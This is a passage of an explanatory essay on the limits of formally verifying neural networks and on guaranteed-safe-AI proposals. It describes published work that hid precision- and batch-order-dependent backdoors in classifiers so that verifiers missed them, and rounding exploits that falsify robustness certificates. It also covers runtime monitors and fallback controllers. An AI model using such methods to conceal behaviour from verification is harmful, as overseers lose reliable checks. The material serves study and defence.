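The certificates cover only the recorded inputs, as Andric acknowledges. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, these were four short prompts with 90 tokens in total and ten harder ones with 251. Five blocks matched about equally well on both sets, which suggests but doesn't prove that the results hold for other inputs.

The extracted blocks in these experiments are not simplified either, because they have the same design as the originals and use copies of their weights. Unsurprisingly, a version of TinyLlama built entirely from them predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. The test shows that Andric's software can reproduce the model's calculations, but it doesn't recover a readable mechanism.

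Andric also provides a computer-checked proof of the general formula behind the ten-layer example above. Applying the formula to every input requires knowing the largest possible error in each block, but the certificates contain only the largest error on recorded prompts. The formula also requires a limit on how much each block can enlarge an error. For five TinyLlama blocks, Andric calculated limits between about 160,000 and 600,000. At those rates, an error of 0.002 in the first of these blocks could grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸ after the other four, whereas the largest difference Andric measured in the model was about 2.

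## What would a verified algorithm guarantee, and what would it leave open?

Suppose researchers extract a program from a network and prove that the program is correct. To conclude that a product built on the network is safe, they would still need several other claims to be true:

| Claim | What can support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures what people want | Review by people who know the subject | It leaves out a case that matters |
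| The program meets the specification | A proof that a computer checks | The proof checker has a bug |
| The network gives the same answers as the program | A proof for a stated set of inputs, or tests on samples | They disagree on inputs nobody tested |
| The running software computes what the mathematical network does | Limits on rounding errors | Rounding changes an answer |
| The world fits the assumptions in the proof | Measurements, and monitoring during use | Conditions change |

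If any of these claims is false, the product may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

### Proving the right thing

The binary addition program that Michaud and colleagues extracted with MIPS shows how easily a specification can leave something out. The published version adds two ten-digit binary numbers and outputs ten digits. It omits the final carry, so it returns 0 for 1,023 plus 1. This is wrong if the specification requires the full sum but correct if it requires only the last ten binary digits, and a proof cannot establish which one people want.

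Mathematicians have the same problem when they write theorems in Lean, the proof-checking language. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. But the post's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

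Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who heard only that the papers came with Lean proofs could easily assume that all their main theorems had been verified.

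Using AI to write specifications doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning.

### Trusting the proof

Once there is a specification, a proof that a program meets it can be extremely reliable. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof, so people have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

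Kernels can have bugs too. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. After two investigations into such bugs in August 2026, Lean added four more kernels. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory the proof relies on is consistent.

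That proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, so Lean also includes con-ron, a version written in another programming language with its own compiler. Both versions would have to accept a false proof for it to pass, which would probably require two unrelated bugs. The claim that a program meets its specification can therefore be the best supported of the five.

### From the program to the network

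Suppose the program is right on at least 95% of inputs from some source, and the network gives the same answer on at least 90% of them, the threshold that Huang and colleagues used for successful decompilation. In the worst case, the program's errors and the disagreements fall on different inputs:

inputs on which the network may be wrong ≤ 5% + 10% = 15%

The network is therefore right on at least 85% of inputs. If 95% and 90% are exact figures and each input has only one right answer, the network's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It reaches 95% if the network is right and the program is wrong in half of the disagreements.

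If the program is right on every input, the network is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their rate of agreement is the network's accuracy. Comparing them on 1,000 samples therefore gives the same estimate as checking the network's answers on those samples against known correct answers. The program may be a convenient source of those answers, but proving it correct doesn't make the estimate more certain. To learn more about the network from the proof, someone has to prove that the network agrees with the program, or use the program to work out where the network is likely to fail.

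The 85% figure also applies only to inputs from the same source. If some inputs become up to twice as common after the product's release, the network could be wrong up to 30% of the time. If some become seven times as common, the limit on the error rate exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. An adversary could reduce the network's accuracy to zero by choosing only inputs on which it fails.

Testing on samples also gives only an estimate of how often the program and the network agree. If they agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.3% of inputs from the same source, or 3,000 in a million.

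A proof that a network's output stays close to a program's, like those Hadad and colleagues produced for circuits, avoids these problems for the inputs it covers. Suppose a verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most 0.2 on a certain set of inputs. If the program's output is never above 0.7 on that set, the network's is never above 0.9, even on inputs an adversary chooses from it. But if the specification requires an output below 0.8, this proof isn't enough, even though the program meets the requirement. The program has to meet its specification with enough room to allow for the difference.

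### How rounding broke "verified" networks

Most verifiers, as mentioned earlier, ignore rounding. Computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the number of bits and on the order of the steps:

| Calculation | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
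|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to a verifier's results. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier only just declared the network robust, then searched for small changes that rounding would turn into mistakes. They tried 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photos, each with five ways of running the calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network got wrong even though the verifier had ruled this out.

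These images were unusually close to the network's decision boundary. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) searched around ordinary test images using three normally trained networks and found no such failures at the standard sizes of change. Ordinary rounding errors therefore seem unlikely to matter much for networks like these.

The risk is much greater if an adversary can choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the value of each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusted the output layer to cancel this out. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers just above a million are 0.0625 apart, so small differences that the network relies on can disappear. For example, adding a million to 0.35 or 0.40 and then subtracting it gives 0.375 in both cases.

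The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. A certifier certified it as robust on 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. In a similar network for small photos, 370 of the certificates (7.9%) were false. The certifier's formal proof was correct, but it applied to networks that run with exact arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor that depends on the computer running the network. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one in the first row of the table above, and used the result to switch the network's behaviour. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed such backdoors when they were triggered by a precision the verifier didn't use.

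Another of their backdoors depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. With the same software and graphics chip, the network was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time. The verifiers detected this backdoor. They all missed a harder version, but none of the computer set-ups in the experiment triggered that version.

Jia and Rinard point out that proving a slightly stronger property and hoping the margin covers rounding errors gives no guarantee, because an adversary can enlarge the errors. Murray calculates a limit on the rounding errors and requires the network's lead for the right answer to exceed that limit. This requirement rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had shown to be false. A computer has checked the mathematics behind the method, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

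Another solution is to use a coarse grid of allowed numbers. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result. A program that uses only whole numbers of limited size, such as the one for binary addition, has no rounding errors.

### From the software to the world

A system can fail even if its software is correct. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* discusses the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

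According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot online can't see which network produces the answers. Cryptographic signatures can connect a proof to a particular file, but someone also has to check that the company runs that file. *TAO* (2025) describes one way to check. Because different computers round differently, it allows the reported result to differ slightly from a repeated calculation. If the difference is too large, the system narrows the dispute to one operation and rechecks it.

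### Run the program or keep the network?

An extracted program can replace the network, and then the two no longer need to agree, because the proof applies to the program that runs. Anyone can read and test the code. The other claims still matter, but the claim about rounding is much easier to establish for a program that uses only whole numbers.

A system loses some capability when what it has learned is turned into verified code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that this keeps only the part that can be written as code, and compares it to a physicist who can program an algorithm for steering a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their mother. Even for simple tasks, MIPS produced correct programs only about half the time.

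Keeping the network preserves everything it can do, but a proof about the program applies to the network only if the two agree. If someone has only tested that agreement on samples, the program is useful evidence but not a guarantee. It can suggest inputs on which the network may fail, as the bracket-counting circuit did for long lists. It can also reveal a mistake in the algorithm that ordinary tests would probably miss.

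A third option is to let a network act only while a simpler, verified program can still take over safely. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this design, known as a black-box simplex architecture. Imagine a robot that a verified program can always stop within 15 metres. The network controls it and moves it by at most 1 metre at each step. Before each step, a monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle:

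- If it is at least 16 metres, the network can act, because at least 15 metres will remain afterwards.
- If it is less, the verified program takes over and stops the robot.

Nobody has to understand the network or prove anything about its weights. But the guarantee depends on the figure of 15 metres, and on ice the robot might need 30. The specification also only requires the robot not to hit anything, so a robot that never moves would meet it.

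### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proofs like this are the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. They expect interpretability and automated theorem proving to make this practical. Tegmark also helped develop MIPS, which was meant as a small step towards AI systems that people can verify.

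*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes what the AI's actions would cause, a *safety specification* describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the actions against both.

The argument for this approach is that testing can't cover every situation, especially if a capable AI or a hostile person is looking for the gaps. The approach also makes its assumptions explicit, so people can inspect and dispute them. Neither point shows that anyone can build a good enough world model.

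Dickson doubts that this is possible for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, we would need to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring a body's starting state would be just as hard. Scientists needed 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data to map a millionth of a brain.

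Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies that a proof doesn't need exact predictions and can use a model that deliberately overestimates the danger. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would reject some harmless products, including useful gene therapies, but would not approve a virus that can infect people.

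This reduces the problem considerably, but scientists would still need a reliable model of how proteins interact with human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals for verifying biological safety assume knowledge far beyond current science, and points out that we don't know what much of human RNA does. A reader's comment on Ammann's article dismisses the idea that overestimates like this could be both safe and useful. A machine that makes no DNA is certainly safe, so the usefulness of this approach depends on how many useful sequences a trustworthy model would allow, and nobody in the debate gives a figure for that.

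Some proposals are much narrower. A reader of Dickson's article points out that they include DNA machines that can't make certain pathogens, and that a list of forbidden sequences is far easier to specify than harm in general. The guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

Another disagreement is about certainty. Dickson objects to promises of a 0% failure rate, and Ammann answers that a proof can instead set a limit on the probability of failure. But this limit assumes that the world model is right. If the model gives a 1% chance of failure and has a 5% chance of being wrong in some important way, then

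total risk ≤ 1% + 5% = 6%

Reducing the proven risk from 1% to 0.001% would lower the total only to about 5%. Beyond a certain point, checking the model improves safety more than improving the proof does.

Ammann recommends monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they differ. This helps when differences appear early enough to act on, but a monitor may detect an irreversible disaster too late.

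### Properties without a specification

For some properties, people don't know how to write the specification. Dickson gives misinformation as an example. A genuine photo can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so whether a chatbot's answer causes harm may depend on what its user does later. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safety is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

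Honesty is hard to specify formally. A definition might require a network's answers to match what it represents as true. Researchers would then have to identify the part of the network that represents what is true and show that they had identified it correctly on all relevant inputs. An extracted mechanism might help if it were faithful to the network. An easier specification, such as a list of forbidden sentences, would leave out most of what people mean by honesty.

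Ammann suggests using the approach for systems that scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It could also produce software without security holes. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this second use, but argues that verified tools are no substitute for work on the safety of general AI, and that developers who used only such tools could not compete.

Recent research is closer to this more modest goal than to the original hopes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites early methods for measuring how much such models differ from the environments they describe. But it is a research agenda, not a working system for the threats Dickson discusses.

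*Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that monitoring agents as they act is the only approach already used in real products, and that this monitoring covers only one or a few steps ahead. One study in the survey found that blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. A likely reason is that blocking one step may leave a task half finished.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs?

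Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but expected only superhuman AI to be a major help with verification. AI has since become very good at proving theorems. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

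The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof is correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities had checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
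3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

Sutherland (2026) also reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove. People could check all of this without understanding the argument, and only the first check required human judgement about what the mathematics means.

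That judgement can be much harder for other theorems. The Xena blog discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know what the formal theorem means, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

A theorem about a neural network would include its weights, perhaps billions of numbers, but a computer can check that they match the original file. People would have to examine the definitions of the allowed inputs, the forbidden outputs and the computer's arithmetic. The definitions could be short for an addition program and very long for a system that deals with people.

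Researchers already divide the work this way. Murray used AI to develop the formal proofs about rounding errors and personally checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. Michaud and colleagues had to write the proof for their addition program by hand and hoped to automate this step, which now looks much more achievable.

Readability also matters less when proofs are easy to produce. If a computer can find and check a proof about thousands of lines of tangled code, nobody has to follow the code to know that it meets the specification. Readable code still helps people find mistakes in the specification itself. For example, someone who reads the addition program can see that it drops the last carry and ask whether that was intended.

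The hardest step to automate may be proving that a network agrees with its program. AI could write a new compact proof for each kind of network, and might find shorter ones. But some networks make the mistakes that the proof is supposed to rule out, so no such proof exists for them. Others may be correct only because thousands of small errors happen to cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation. If so, even a perfect theorem prover would have to check an enormous number of cases.
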